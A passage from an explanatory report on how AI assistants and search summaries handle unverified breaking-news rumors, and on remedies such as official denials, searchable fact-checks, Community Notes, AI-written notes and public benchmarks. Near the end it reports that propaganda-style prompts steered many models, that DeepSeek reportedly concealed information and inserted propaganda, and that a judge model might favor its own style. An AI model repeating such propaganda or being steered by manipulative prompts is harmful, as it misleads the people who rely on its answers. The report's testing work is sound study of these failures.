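Giving more weight to officials and established outlets in search results could suppress rumors that later prove true. After the Butler shooting, such a search would have put the Secret Service's denial first and treated the partly true rumor about refused protection as false. Early reports can also come from people with no reputation. A filter that excluded social media would have left out the video of Ahmed al Ahmed disarming a gunman, which was on X about three hours before 7News named him.

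Small and local publishers could also suffer. When Suzgun and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet and were 79% accurate, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. On one question, English sources put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 10% to 12%, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. Ratings that favor famous English-language sites could make this worse. The Australian research center ADM+S reports a study of Google's AI summaries that warns of "algorithmic gatekeeping", in which a company's software selects which sources people see and how they are packaged.

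An assistant can use a source's reliability to decide how firmly to state a claim, without using it to decide whether to mention the claim. On July 14, 2024, for example, it could accurately have said, "The Secret Service denies this, and no independent account is available." An assistant could also give officials less weight when they describe their own conduct, and a written background check could include that warning. For a particular event, an assistant could give more weight to a local newspaper with a reporter at the scene than to a national site that is copying other outlets.

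This reply works for weighting and labeling but not for filtering, because readers can't judge a claim the assistant has removed. Filtering out sites with a record of fabrication is easier to defend than filtering out small or unknown ones. Labeling may backfire with some readers, but an assistant that presents an official denial as settled fact gives readers no way to find out that it might be wrong.

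### What the companies say they do

Google has the clearest published rule. In its May 2024 post *AI Overviews*, the company said it aims not to show its AI summaries for "hard news topics, where freshness and factuality are important". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) provides a partial check, using data from Newzdash, a company that tracks news in search results. Summaries appeared for 5.38% of searches about breaking news and major headlines, compared with 14.40% for national news and 60.51% for health.

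The rule has exceptions, and Google may be relaxing it. Google showed a summary about the hunt for Kirk's killer and for most of the questions in NPR's test. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* reports that the summaries are starting to appear more often for breaking news. In July 2026, SEO-Day's *Top Stories live in Google AI Overviews* reported that Google had begun placing news updates and links to top stories inside the summaries for US mobile users, especially for developing topics. That could put fresh reporting beside the answer, but it also means Google's software summarizes more events while they are still unfolding.

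When NPR asked about its test, OpenAI pointed to an instruction in the Model Spec, its published document on how OpenAI models should behave. Under that instruction, the assistant should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". This doesn't settle what the assistant should do when reliable sources have published nothing yet.

Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or when sources may have a particular viewpoint. Meta said it builds in protections at every stage, from filtering training data to safety training. Filtering training data can't catch false pages published after training. NPR's encouraging results are only a limited check on these companies' statements, because fact-checkers had already had time to examine many of the false narratives.

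The table grades the evidence for each measure. Proxies are tests on older, artificial or settled questions.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Help before a correction exists? | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighting pages by source | Health documents and planted falsehoods | Only if a reliable page addresses the claim | Tested only on proxies |
| Filtering out unreliable pages | Planted falsehoods | Yes, if the assistant then declines to answer | Tested only on proxies |
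| Checking the question's premise | Settled facts and cancer questions | A little, but it may reject true reports | Tested only on proxies |
| Asking for a second look | Artificial tasks, older questions and Caulfield's own tests | Rarely | Tested only on proxies |
| Marking claims unverified, with a time stamp | Political headlines, without a time stamp | Yes | Label tested only on proxies |
| Abstaining on recent events | Audits of false claims then spreading | Yes, but it also withholds true reports | Tested on fresh rumors, without a controlled comparison |
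| Re-running answers after corrections | The same questions before and after fact-checks | No | Tested on fresh rumors, without a comparison group |
| Licensed news feeds | Indirect, from differences between chatbots | Sometimes, by confirming that an event happened | Untested |

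## What can officials, fact-checkers and platforms do?

An assistant can't cite a correction that nobody has published. In the earlier example with invented figures, pages repeating a rumor appear at 20 an hour from the start, and corrective pages appear at 40 an hour from hour 13. A search at hour 4 finds only the rumor. If corrections began at hour 3, a ten-page search at hour 4 would have a 1.7% chance of missing them all. Publishing twice as many corrective pages from hour 13 would not help at hour 4. When the first correction appears depends mostly on people outside the AI companies.

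### When officials deny a rumor

Andrews, Fichet and colleagues (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians*, traced two false rumors that an official Twitter account denied. The first began during the Sydney hostage siege of December 2014, when a radio host said police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a suburb with many Muslim residents. The claim reached Twitter at 11:29 a.m. Over the next two and a half hours, 493 tweets supported it and 736 denied it.

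At 12:50 p.m. the Australian Federal Police tweeted that the reports were incorrect. A minute later people were posting 62 denials a minute, 56 of them retweets of the police. Tweets supporting the rumor had already fallen below four a minute before the police tweeted, and they never rose above two a minute afterward. A reporter had denied the rumor half an hour before the police did, citing police and local community sources. The police tweet may have prevented a revival, but it didn't cause the main decline.

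The second case, from January 10, 2015, is stronger. A flight-tracking website wrongly showed a plane from the Canadian airline WestJet sending the code for a hijacking. By 4:45 p.m., about half an hour after the first tweet, people were posting some 400 tweets a minute supporting the rumor. WestJet denied it at 4:53. Tweets denying the rumor rose from fewer than ten a minute at 4:45 to more than 500 at 4:55, while supporting tweets began a steady, permanent decline.

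Andrews and colleagues accept that tweet records can't prove that a denial caused a rumor to decline. They also chose these two rumors from a larger set partly because each had a fast, strong correction involving an official account. The cases are therefore good examples of what a denial can do, but they can't show how often denials work.

News organizations helped spread the Lakemba rumor. Retweets of local television news accounts made up 47% of the tweets supporting it. Only one of those accounts corrected itself, and its correction got 32 retweets, compared with 62 for its false report. In the WestJet case, a "breaking news" account called PzFeed got 1,906 retweets for its reports of a hijacking and 385 for its corrections. An assistant that trusted established outlets could have repeated the Lakemba story for an hour or more.

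WestJet responded quickly partly because it took a risk. Nobody was on duty that Saturday evening, and an employee at home noticed the rumor. The plane was about to land, so staff could not contact the crew. They posted "almost confirmed" information at once instead of waiting five minutes for confirmation. Afterward the airline wrote 100 stock tweets that executives approved in advance, so staff would not need a manager's permission in an emergency.

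WestJet's information was right, but the Secret Service's flat denial after the Butler shooting was partly wrong, and the FBI director wrongly announced that Charlie Kirk's killer was in custody. Errors like these do extra harm when search engines and assistants favor official sources. Silence is harmful too. Rumors on the locked-down campus that Jones and Silver studied peaked during a 90-minute gap in official updates.

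Officials can reduce both risks by limiting an early statement to what they know first-hand and including the time. In Lakemba, the police could have explained what witnesses saw by adding that 20 officers had visited the local mosque that day on a scheduled tour, which probably started the rumor. Andrews and colleagues did not test different wordings, though, and no wording will persuade people who think the police are lying. A reporter with sources in the neighborhood may be more convincing to them.

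A denial also has to be somewhere an assistant can read it, unlike the one Denmark's Defense Command emailed to NewsGuard. A short statement with the date and time on an open web page is more useful to an assistant than the same words in an email or image.

### Writing a fact-check that a search can find

Wack and colleagues searched Google for fact-checks of election stories. For each story, two researchers separately wrote queries that added "fact check" to a short description of the claim, and they examined the first ten results. The study measures what a careful reader could find, but it doesn't compare different ways of writing fact-checks.

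Most advice on the subject is therefore reasoning from how search works. The table separates it from what researchers have tested.

| Advice | Reason | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the rumor's own names and phrases | People who have heard the rumor search for those words | Not tested on fact-checks |
| Put the verdict early in the headline | Search engines cut off long headlines | Not tested; the Sutherland Springs headline is an example |
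| Publish a short version early and update it | Most sharing happens before the first fact-check | Researchers have measured the delay but not this remedy |
| Date both the claim and the correction | Old pictures and stories return as new ones | Swapping dates between pages changed models' answers |
| Summarize the verdict and evidence in a few lines | A model can use a short, direct passage | Tested with summaries that researchers supplied |

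Based on the first two rows, a page about a rumored gray van at a power station could use a headline such as "No evidence of a gray van at the power station, police say". A page headed "What we know about Tuesday's explosion" might contain the same information but rank far lower when someone searches for the van.

The last row has the best evidence, from the experiment in which models judged claims far better when the prompt included summaries of PolitiFact articles. Web search helped much less, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center says its value depends on how the query is worded and which sources the search favors. The experiment supports writing good summaries, but the models were given them and did not have to find them on the open web.

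The language of a correction also matters, because one that exists only in Latvian may do little for a person who asks in Russian. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports a test in which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga put 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election to four AI applications in three languages. Over ten weeks the researchers collected 18,263 answers. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. An answer can cite such a source without repeating its claims.

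### Community Notes

When a volunteer proposes a Community Note on X, other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public can see the note only after it has about ten ratings and an algorithm finds that contributors who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

Most community notes never become visible. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) studied 237,677 posts and found that 10.1% of the notes on them became visible. On the health posts that *Beyond the Crowd* examined, 87.9% of notes never received enough votes for a verdict.

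Even notes that become visible are slow to appear. Chuai and colleagues found a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its visible note, but posts that received one got half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within about six hours. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports a median of 14.3 hours.

Once a note appears, people share the post much less. Chuai and colleagues compared posts that had visible notes with similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. They estimated that a note reduced later reposts by an average of 62.0%, starting at 38.6% in the first hour. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with an average of posts that had spread in the same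 way until the note appeared but never got a visible note themselves, and estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 46.1%.

Over a post's whole life, however, Slaughter and colleagues found only 11.6% fewer reposts. Since notes cut later reposts by 46.1%, only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note (11.6 / 46.1), so even a note that stopped all further sharing would have cut the total by about 25%. This timing also explains why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect of the program on total retweets and likes.

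Estimates of how much a note reduces sharing after it appears may be somewhat high. Notes often become visible around the time news reports refute the claim, and those reports may also discourage sharing. Posts whose notes stayed hidden may also have been less clearly false.

For assistants, the effect on deletion may matter more than the effect on sharing, because a deleted post stops appearing in search results once search engines update their indexes. Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* reports that users deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display, compared with 8.6% of those whose notes scored just below it. Notes just above and just below the threshold should be similar in quality, so the difference probably comes from display.

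Volunteers who write Community Notes rely on professional fact-checkers, so they don't replace them. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes on claims already known to be misleading were especially likely to cite fact-checking sites.

### Notes written by AI

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that language models be allowed to write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes becoming visible each day had risen by 86% by September 2026.

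X's own AI writer, built on versions of Grok, wrote 52% of the notes that became visible in June 2026. It looks for posts that users have flagged, including those where people have asked Grok in the replies whether the claim is true. Two models draft notes, and other models reject drafts that seem weak or poorly sourced. The writer later deletes notes that get bad ratings, so that volunteers don't waste time on them. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

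When the AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the AI writer was first 60% of the time. But human raters still have to approve its notes, and faster drafting won't help much if too few people rate them. Of the notes without a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. The AI writer also has to wait for users to notice a post. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the broadest list available to AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the narrowest.

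The quality of AI-written notes is less of a worry than it might seem. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X, and raters judged 13.07% of its notes helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The AI notes came later, so they had less time to collect ratings.

The evidence is weakest for the first hours of a crisis. Miller and colleagues report that notes written by people often did best on fast-changing topics, and their AI writer can decline to write when it lacks sources. The process could also become circular, because Grok cites Community Notes and other versions of Grok now write many of those notes. Human raters guard against this, but in the first hours they can check notes only against what is already online.

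### Warning people before the rumor arrives

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a common persuasion trick before they encounter it. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran short YouTube video advertisements about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating. Viewers who answered a test question within a day recognized the technique about 5% more often than people who had not seen the videos. The gain is small, but a cheap advertisement can reach millions of people.

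Warnings about specific rumors come closer to what officials would need. Mitchell Linegar, Betsy Sinclair and colleagues used a language model to help draft articles rebutting expected election myths, then gave them to 4,293 registered American voters. Belief in those myths fell, and the effect was still there a week later.

Lasting effects seem to need reminders. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues tested a browser game in which players learn to produce fake news. Its benefits lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but faded within about two months when they did not. Officials can time a warning for an election because they know the date in advance, but they can't do that for an attack.

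Officials, fact-checkers and platforms can prepare for types of rumor that recur. After many shootings, people claim that the victims were actors or that there was a second gunman. They could publish a page explaining these patterns before the next attack, and models could also learn from it in training. This has not been tested as a way to improve assistants' answers. The page could not name the new place or victims, so it would probably rank low in searches for those names.

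### Public tests of assistants

Estonia has a public benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 14 Russian propaganda narratives, using 75 questions in three languages with neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means the model repeated Russian talking points (The Decoder, *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*). BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on the results, stressed that propaganda-style prompts could still steer many models.

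Anthropic's models ranked highest, led by Claude Fable 5, and models from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, also scored the answers and could favor those written in its own style. Specialists from Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, checked its judgments, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

The Estonian benchmark tested models without web search, so it measures whether a model recognizes familiar propaganda. That is useful when a new rumor resembles an old one, but it shows little about what an assistant does when a search returns pages about a new rumor. The NATO centre's test of answers about Latvia's election is closer to that situation because the researchers repeated their questions before and after a real event, but they counted the sources cited, not the errors.

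Governments also test AI models themselves. According to Sarah Cook, Estonia's foreign intelligence service examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and reported that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" on questions about Estonian security. Such a warning helps people choose a model, but outsiders can't use it to track whether the model improves unless the service publishes its questions and the model's answers.

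Full Fact is developing its own benchmark. It argues that no independent body checks, in the public interest, whether AI services give accurate, timely and consistent information. Its reporters already question AI assistants before and after publishing each fact-check, so a benchmark built on that routine would have fresh claims to test. The benchmark would need to record every claim tested, unlike the trial's list of 39 errors.

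The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms and search engines, including X and Google Search, to assess risks to public debate and public security each year and to pay for independent audits. In a crisis, the European Commission can order them to assess their part in it and respond. But the Act doesn't limit errors in AI answers or require a company to report when its assistant wrongly names someone as a gunman.
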